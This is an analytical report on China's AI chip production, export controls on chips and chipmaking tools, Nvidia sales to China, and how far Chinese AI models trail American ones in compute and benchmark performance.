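Huawei relied largely on foreign parts for its AI chips in 2025. A teardown of the 910C, its leading AI chip that year, found dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

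Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production for the year shows how much still depends on memory from abroad:

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
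| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The smuggling figures are the weakest, since Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls them highly speculative.

The 950PR is one way Huawei copes with the shortage. A model first processes a whole request at once, which takes a lot of calculation, then generates its answer piece by piece, which requires repeatedly fetching its weights from memory. The 950PR's memory is too slow for the chip to do the second stage well, so Huawei sells the chip for the first stage and reserves HBM for the 950DT.

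China's main hope for more HBM is CXMT, its largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch AI, expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing an AI chip. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports that JP Morgan analysts estimate processors take six months to make at SMIC and two more to package and assemble. Wafers that CXMT starts in late 2026 will therefore mostly reach data centres in 2027.

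### Huawei's roadmap

The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places the 950PR higher, between the H100 and the newer H200. The difference probably comes from comparing the 950's 4-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed, since the H100 has no special circuits for 4-bit calculation. That comparison is fair for a model that runs well on 4-bit numbers, but it overstates the relative performance of Huawei's chip for most training.

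Huawei plans to double the performance of each chip with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. Because SMIC's process will barely improve, most of that gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package, and both increase the risk of defects. The 970 would roughly match the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei would still be about four years behind.

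Huawei plans to stack one layer of processor circuits on another in its AI chips from 2030, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is trying the method on phone chips first because they are smaller and produce much less heat. Stacking fits more transistors into a given area without finer lithography, but both dies must work. At the defect rate in the table, about half of stacked pairs of phone dies would work, but fewer than 2% of pairs of 800 mm² dies would. Huawei would need much better yields to use the method for AI chips. Nvidia is expected to stack its own, denser dies from 2028.

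Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips and uses nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. A newer system, due at the end of 2026, will connect up to 8,192. Epoch AI considers networking the area where Huawei competes best, though data may have to pass through several shared links to reach a distant chip, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well the network performs. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

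### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026 will equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, while Nvidia's 5.9 million will equal 23 million. That puts Huawei's output at just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. Other estimates are lower or higher mostly because they count different things.

| Source | Year | Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | What it counts |
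|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2025, 2026 and 2027 | 5%, 4% and 2% | Generous guesses of 0.8, 2 and 4 million Huawei chips |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Just under 4% | Chips with memory from any source |
| Calculated from Epoch AI's figures | 2026 | About 2% | Chips with Chinese memory of any kind |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | About 0.5% | Chips with Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI | 2028 | About 1% | Chips with Chinese HBM |
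| Epoch AI | 2028 | 3.2% | Total memory bandwidth of chips with Chinese HBM |

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts a falling share even though it assumes that Huawei doubles its chip production every year, because Nvidia also increases production and improves its chips faster. Epoch AI's estimates for chips with Chinese HBM rise because CXMT starts from almost nothing. Epoch AI also finds that a 950DT, if it costs about $20,000, would provide as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which matters to buyers who mainly want to run models.

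Estimates of China's capacity are much higher when they count only dies, but an AI chip also needs memory. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else, though SMIC has other customers. If SMIC made 20,000 wafers a month for Huawei, at 25 chips per wafer, that would be enough for 6 million Ascend 950s a year. With enough memory for all of them, they would equal about 3 million H100s, or 13% of Nvidia's 2026 output.

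Revenue provides a check that doesn't depend on modelling factory output. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter that ended in October. At that rate, Huawei's annual sales would be about 3% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI attributes about 80% of the computing power China makes to Huawei, and including other Chinese chipmakers would bring the 2026 share to only about 5%.

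The gap will probably remain large in 2030. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year. That would be up to twenty times its 2026 output, but still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. This supports Amodei's claim that China will be short of chips for several years. It also suggests that China could add about as much computing power in 2030 as the United States added in a year only a few years earlier.

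### Controls on chipmaking tools

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the machines that an advanced chip factory needs, and each has its own export rules. The first important restriction was informal. During President Trump's first term, Washington could not block a Chinese customer's order for an EUV machine from ASML because the machine contained too little American technology. American officials instead showed the Dutch prime minister an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch government let the export licence lapse, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to China.

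In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences for a wide range of tools going to advanced Chinese factories, and for parts that Chinese companies would use to build their own chipmaking machines. Japan added licence requirements for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands extended its requirements to the best DUV machines the same year. In September 2024 the Netherlands also took over from the United States the licensing of two older DUV models.

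#### What the allies still allow

American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are not allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese factories. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron still are, even where their governments would no longer allow them to sell the same machine. Servicing matters because chipmaking machines need constant adjustment and new parts. SMIC also depends more on its DUV machines than TSMC does, since it uses each of them several times on the finest layers.

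China can buy some tools from one ally but not another. Lam Research needs a licence to sell China the machines that etch connections through stacked chips, but Tokyo Electron makes similar ones that Japan doesn't control. No country in the group restricts most of the machines that bond stacked dies, which Huawei needs for LogicFolding. At Besi, a Dutch leader in one type of bonding machine, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

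Slow coordination on export controls has given Chinese companies time to stock up on chipmaking equipment. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Export controls can make those machines harder to maintain and add to, but can't remove them.

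#### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in April 2026, would make the allies' rules as strict as America's. It would ban sales of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would also restrict other sales to factories connected with SMIC, Huawei, CXMT, the memory maker YMTC and the foundry Hua Hong. The American government would have 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls, with a possible 90-day extension. After that, the Commerce Department would have to apply American restrictions directly to foreign-made machines.

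An earlier version of MATCH would have effectively banned servicing at the listed factories. Eastland reports that the final version instead requires companies to get American permission, so its effect will depend on how often the Commerce Department grants it. Like the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, MATCH was due to go into the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law in early December.

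The Dutch government is trying to stop the MATCH Act. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that foreign minister Tom Berendsen said during a visit to Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on "making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". The European Commission also opposes the bill. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that it would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has a financial interest in the outcome, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Hindustan Times adds that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are used in cars and household electronics, and that fewer DUV machines would mean fewer of these chips.

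Supporters can answer that SMIC uses the same machines for Huawei's AI chips, and that a buyer can easily move a machine from one production line to another. They have a good case on servicing, because the allies' rules undo part of what the American rules achieve. The case for a countrywide DUV ban is weaker, because China already has hundreds of machines, SMIC has spare advanced capacity for Ascend chips, and memory is the tighter limit. A ban would help mainly by slowing the memory maker CXMT, which needs lithography machines to expand. The negotiating period would also give Chinese companies up to eight more months to buy machines.

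### Did the controls speed up China's effort?

Beijing set up a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, eight years before the controls. A second fund, in 2019, had about 204 billion yuan (47% more), and a third, in May 2024, had 344 billion (69% more than the second). The controls may have made the third fund larger, but spending was already rising before they began.

Other figures began rising later. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market grew from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI chip production will almost double in 2026, and the revenue of Cambricon, another Chinese designer, doubled in the first half of the year. SMIC used only about 75% of its capacity in 2023, the year after the controls began, but 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and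 hikes wafer prices* attributes the increase mostly to export controls, which forced Chinese AI companies to order from domestic manufacturers. SMIC's own explanation gives that view less support, since it says the new demand came mostly from chips other than processors, such as power-management parts for data centres.

The dates alone can't show what caused the growth. The global AI boom began within weeks of the October 2022 rules and would have increased Chinese orders anyway. American pressure also began before 2022, since the US government had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. Opponents of the controls could therefore count the second chip fund as a response to American restrictions too.

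Tools that China can still import provide a better test of whether export controls drive it to make its own. Naura, a Chinese equipment maker, unveiled a machine for bonding stacked dies in March 2026, although Chinese factories could legally buy such machines from abroad. That suggests China would be developing replacements even without controls, unless Naura was preparing for controls it expected later. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a Chinese state media article, makes the same claim more broadly, citing observers who call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, the controls did little to cause the shift, but selling chips to China won't reverse it.

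### What happened when Washington allowed sales

The US government has twice tested Huang's prediction that Chinese companies would buy American chips instead of Huawei's, first with the H20 and then with the H200.

Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, nearly all before the US government required a licence. The Trump administration later agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, but by then Beijing was discouraging purchases. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s. It blamed geopolitics and growing Chinese competition.

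The H200 was about six times as powerful as the H20. Soon after Trump approved it in December 2025, Nvidia told Chinese customers that it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). Chinese officials held emergency meetings and considered requiring H200 buyers to buy a set proportion of Chinese chips too. They also asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

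The companies wanted many more Nvidia H200 chips than Beijing let in. In November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to two unnamed people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server sold unofficially in mainland China for over 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times its price a year earlier. Officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, mainly for training, and wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips.

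An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would equal about two-thirds of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. The count may be too high, though. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that this figure includes other chips of the same generation. Even if all of that revenue came from the 600,000 H200s, it would be only $4,000 per chip, far below their price. If the count is right, Nvidia must have sold most of them in other quarters or not yet recorded the sales.

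Nvidia stopped these shipments in November without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, a weaker product that meets the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

Huang was right that Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, but because of Beijing's limits, American permission to sell has taken little business from Huawei. Those who wanted to deny China the chips warned that H200 sales would quickly strengthen Chinese AI, but Beijing has so far kept most of the chips out. It may let more in if the shortage gets worse.

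### Data that would settle the question

Researchers can test the forecasts of Chinese output by taking apart new Ascend chips to see where the memory was made. If Huawei sells many more than 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, or if its annual output of such chips reaches the equivalent of 1 million H100s well before 2028, export controls will work for less time than their supporters expect. If researchers still find Korean memory in the chips they take apart in 2027, Huawei will still depend on stockpiled and smuggled memory.

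Researchers could test whether export controls speed up China's self-reliance by comparing Chinese suppliers' share of sales for each type of chipmaking tool before and after foreign governments restricted it, and making the same comparison for unrestricted tools. If the share grew much more for restricted tools, the controls probably caused the difference. Customs data and toolmakers' accounts contain much of the necessary information.

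The effect of American chip sales on Huawei is harder to measure because it can only be estimated from purchasing records. The most useful records would show how many of Huawei's Ascend chips each company that received 10,000 H200s ordered before and after receiving them. If those orders fell compared with those of similar companies that received none, American sales take business from Huawei, unless Huawei sold every chip it made to other buyers anyway.

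## How far a shortage of computing power slows Chinese AI

Chinese AI models trail the best American ones by only a few months, even though the leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress estimated that ratio, which already counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. People who doubt the export controls can point to the small gap as a sign that chips matter less than the controls assume. But four explanations could each be partly right:

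- Chinese developers have better algorithms, so they need fewer chips.
- They copy from American models.
- They train on American chips that they smuggled or rented.
- The usual tests make Chinese models look closer to the frontier than they are.

### How many months behind

Researchers measure the gap in months by giving a Chinese model a set of test tasks, called a benchmark, and finding the first American model to reach the same score. The gap is the time between the two models' releases.

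Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. It also compared open-weight with closed models and found a gap of only four months in the first part of 2026. This is nearly a comparison of Chinese with American models, because the strongest open-weight models have lately been Chinese.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reported how well two Chinese models could hack, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best American models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of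 six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind on a wider set of tests.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes two newer results, one on hacking and one on whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general index, since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
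| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and American models, nine benchmarks | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, furniture photographs | About 7 months |
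| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). OpenAI had launched its model only a week earlier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01, argues that K3 had not really caught up. A joint British and American government test supports that view, because K3 was far behind the American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But the US government's CAISI based its estimate of K3's hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

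A gap given as a percentage is harder to interpret than one given in months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference in performance at around 3%. A model that solves 96% of the tasks in a test is only three points behind one that solves 99%, but it fails four times as often.

### Why the tests may understate the gap

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, or train it on the questions by accident. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which don't always run them well. CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 rests partly on two tests that developers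 could not have seen, which may be one reason it is larger than Epoch AI's figure of four months.

Release dates can understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's analyst adds two months to the lead for this reason, which would raise Epoch AI's average from seven months to nine.

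### Why so little compute costs only about a year

The Institute for Progress calculates that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. A simple model shows why the lead isn't longer. Suppose a developer's "effective compute" is its number of chips multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use them, and that this grows at the same rate for everyone. A developer with fewer chips then reaches each level of ability later:

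Lag in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A country with one-sixteenth of its rival's computing power would lag by 13 months if effective compute grew about thirteenfold a year. Growth could be that fast if algorithms became four times as efficient each year, as Amodei guessed, and developers also used a little over three times as many chips. At that rate, halving the country's relative compute would add only about three months to its lag. If effective compute grew only fourfold a year, the sixteenfold disadvantage would mean a lag of two years.

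China's observed lag of seven to nine months is therefore four to six months shorter than its compute alone would predict. The institute estimates that copying through distillation shortens the lag by about 6.5 months. That would account for the whole difference without any contribution from better algorithms, but ChinaTalk's analyst says there is little evidence for this estimate. The analyst also thinks that following a few months behind has other benefits. For example, a Chinese developer can often buy older training data for much less than American companies paid, and can use methods that others have already shown to work.

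### What better algorithms can explain

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150, so Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 within six months using about an eleventh of the compute. At Amodei's rate, ordinary progress over that time would account for a factor of about two. Moonshot's own ideas, copying and errors in the estimates would have to account for the remaining factor of about six. The errors could be large, since Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

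Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that better algorithms close the gap only if they help Chinese developers more than American ones. American companies can use any method that a Chinese developer publishes. A shortage gives engineers a stronger reason to look for more efficient methods, but it leaves them fewer chips to test their ideas on.

### DeepSeek's low training cost

DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, puts the cost of training at about $5.6 million. This is based on 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips.

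Much of the saving came from the model's design. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If V3 had used all its weights for every token, the same training would have taken 18 times as many operations. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster than 16-bit ones.

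The $5.6 million in DeepSeek's report covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier research and trial runs, salaries, and the cost of serving users. The run lasted just under two months and used 2,048 chips, about 4% of the 50,000 Hopper chips DeepSeek reportedly had. The company may therefore have had many more chips for experiments than the $5.6 million suggests.

DeepSeek has complained of a shortage of computing power. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to training it with less compute. Although developers have some motive to blame chips for a model's weaknesses, a Chinese company has no obvious motive to help Washington justify its controls.

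### Signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined 4,000 popular models and found that few developers disclose what hardware they use. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the non-profit Unemployment Labs, claimed that the weights of six Chinese models showed traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. The models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, and all had been released since April 2026.

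DePue's method depends on how a GPU produces random numbers. Before training, a program fills the model with random values calculated from a starting number called a seed. The GPU divides this work among its processor cores, so the same seed gives a different arrangement of values on a chip with a different number of cores. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*, the B200 and B300 have 148 cores, while the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training leaves some of the original values almost unchanged, and DePue searched for the seed and number of cores that would reproduce them.

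DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a real B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of weights he tested, 445 of them exactly. An H100 could not reproduce them. He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it identified the hardware correctly every time.

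An exact match in hundreds of rows is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so it is strong evidence of which chips generated the starting values. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the training, because a developer could start a model on one kind of chip and continue training it on another. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his results, but he doesn't name them. By mid-November no outside group had fully repeated his tests on physical chips.

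The traces also don't show where the chips were or who owned them. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that the chips could have been in a data centre outside China, so the developers may not have broken any export law. Before November 2026, most lawyers seem to have thought that renting such chips abroad was legal.

Other allegations do place Blackwells inside China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises a report, based on unnamed sources, that smugglers dismantled foreign data centres and shipped the chips to DeepSeek. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and called the idea far-fetched. In February 2026 a senior American official alleged that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, according to Deccan Herald's *China’s DeepSeek Trains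 AI on Nvidia Blackwell Chip Despite US Export Ban*. The official didn't say how the government got this information. Nvidia declined to comment, DeepSeek did not immediately respond, and the Chinese embassy objected to the "expansive use of export controls".

If DePue is right, some of China's best models were built with chips that the controls were meant to keep out of the country, so the small gap shows that the controls leaked and is poor evidence that chips don't matter. Critics can reply that controls this leaky have failed. That is a fair criticism of how Washington enforced them, but it is at least as good a reason to close the leaks as to lift the controls.

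However, Chinese developers don't seem to need Blackwells to stay close to the frontier. DePue found traces of only the older Hopper chips in the latest models he examined from Z.ai, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. Z.ai's models were among the strongest open-weight models of 2026. It's impossible to tell from these traces whether the chips were H800s that Nvidia sold legally or smuggled H100s, so smuggled chips may have helped produce even these models.

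### One strong model or millions of users

Training one strong model takes a tiny share of China's chips. 5,000 H100s running at half their top speed could complete Kimi K2.5's training run in about four weeks, and China had the equivalent of roughly 1.9 million H100s of its own at the end of 2025. A shortage should hurt more when a developer has to serve many users, run many AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) or test many ideas.

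Running a model takes about two operations per active weight per token. If a million customers each had an agent that processed 10 million tokens a day with a model the size of V3, the agents would use more operations in five days than V3's whole training run did. Real systems save some of this work by storing earlier results, but agents can use far more tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million for a single simulated attack.

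This demand is growing because Chinese models are now good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow quickly. A developer that sells more of this work has fewer chips left for research. Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting customers' needs took most of his team's compute, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

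The newsletter Gradient Flow argues that much of a model's improvement comes from repeated experiments, which chip shortages slow down. The effect would be hard to see in any single model but could build up over several generations.

Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* concludes that Chinese developers often run finished models on Chinese-made chips but rarely use those chips for the main training of large models. This may change, since DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027, according to Singh.

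### Prices, rationing and delays

Chinese models are often cheap, which seems odd if their developers are short of chips. *Bloomberg Businessweek* and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports the cost of four of them:

| Model | Developer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Alibaba | $4.08 |
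| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $4.35 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $11.91 |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | $48.99 |

The Chinese models cost far less than Anthropic's best one, but OpenAI's budget model was about as cheap as Alibaba's. CAISI similarly found that DeepSeek V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than a small OpenAI model, depending on the benchmark. Chinese developers may charge little because their designs are efficient or because they accept low profits, so low prices don't prove that they have plenty of chips. Foreign companies can also host open-weight models on their own American chips, and this competition holds prices down.

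Rationing is a clearer sign of shortage. DeepSeek stopped customers from adding credit to their accounts for several weeks in February 2025 because it lacked server capacity, and Z.ai limited sales of its coding subscription in January 2026. But American developers face shortages too. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, worldwide demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. The price of a server with eight H200s tripled in a year in mainland China, which points more directly to a Chinese shortage, though Beijing's own import limits are partly responsible.

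Chinese developers have also begun to miss release dates. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing people who spoke to Reuters, reports that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th. One of them blamed part of the delay on American companies' defences against distillation. The remote-access rule probably explains little of the delay, since it took effect only on 19 November, but the same person thought it could push the release into 2027. Moonshot reportedly expects to take a year or more between major models, instead of six months, if it loses its foreign compute. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the overall gap could grow to nine months.

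In the meantime, Z.ai has released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights. The company claims a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, Chinese developers may be able to offset some of their shortage of computing power.

### Isolating the effect of the controls

The effect of the controls depends on how much compute Chinese developers would have without them. They would probably still have less than their American rivals, because they have less money. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If Chinese developers would have a tenth of America's compute without controls, instead of a sixteenth, the earlier formula gives a lag of 11 months instead of 13, so the controls would be adding only two months. If they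 would have a quarter, the controls would be adding more than six. Large orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for Nvidia's permitted chips suggest that at least some Chinese companies could afford much more compute than they have.

Researchers could use the remote-access rule to measure the effect directly, by comparing developers that relied on foreign data centres, as Moonshot apparently did, with developers that mainly used chips in China, before and after 19 November 2026. They could compare how far each group's models lag on private tests, how often the group releases new models and how many tokens it serves. American companies were tightening their defences against distillation at about the same time. If both groups had depended on distillation about equally, those defences would slow both about equally, and any extra delay among developers that used foreign data centres would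 probably come from losing access to chips. The researchers would need to know how much compute each developer had and where it was, which few developers disclose.

Developers with little compute in countries that face no chip controls would provide another comparison. If these developers trail the American frontier by about as much as Chinese developers with similar compute, a shortage of chips probably explains most of China's lag. If they trail by much more, Chinese developers must have better methods or copy more.

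## Making chips at home and China's power to retaliate

The United States depends on Taiwan for AI chips and on China for several minerals used in chips and chipmaking machines. The US government has spent heavily to reduce its dependence on Taiwan, and TSMC now makes some of Nvidia's best processors in Arizona. But TSMC still sends most of them to Taiwan for packaging, and China can still restrict exports of the minerals.

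### What a blockade of Taiwan would cost

By the usual estimate, Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips of all kinds, but there is no public count of AI chips by country. TSMC makes nearly all the AI processors that Nvidia, AMD and Google design, mostly in Taiwan.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would cut world output by 5% in the first year and American output by 3.3%, or about $1 trillion at today's output. It put the cost of a war at about 10% of world output. These figures include lost trade with China and financial losses, so making chips elsewhere would avoid only part of the damage.

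In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association calculated that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmaking would take at least three years and $350 billion. TSMC's experience suggests it would take longer. The company announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and did not begin volume production there until the end of 2024, even though its Taiwanese engineers and suppliers were available throughout. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that a new process now takes five to seven years to develop and bring to full production.

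### Grants, tax credits and a share of Intel

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build chip factories in the United States. The Commerce Department pays each grant in stages as the company meets construction and production targets. TSMC won $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in cheap loans, according to Republic World's *Trump to Break Ground on TSMC’s Arizona Expansion*.

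The act's tax credit could be worth much more than its grants. It originally returned 25% of the cost of a chip factory and its machines, and Congress raised this to 35% in 2025. TSMC has pledged to invest $265 billion in Arizona. If all of that qualified at the higher rate, the credit would be worth about $93 billion, fourteen times TSMC's grants. Some of it won't qualify, because the law covers only projects under construction by the end of 2026. The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State* reports that a second TSMC campus, in Texas, probably depends on Congress extending the credit.

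In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion that the government had promised the company but not yet paid. Taxpayers will share in any profit. But the deal also released Intel from most of the targets attached to its main grant, so the government lost its best means of making Intel build. Intel makes 2-nanometre-generation chips in Arizona. Whether it expands depends on winning large orders from chip designers who now use TSMC.

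### Tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. A January 2026 White House proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, applied it to chips. According to the proclamation, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10% of those it needs.

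The resulting 25% tariff gives Washington its share of H200 sales to China. It hardly affects American AI companies, because it exempts chips for data centres in the United States. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, counts $143.2 billion of computer imports that largely escaped the tariff in the first half of 2026.

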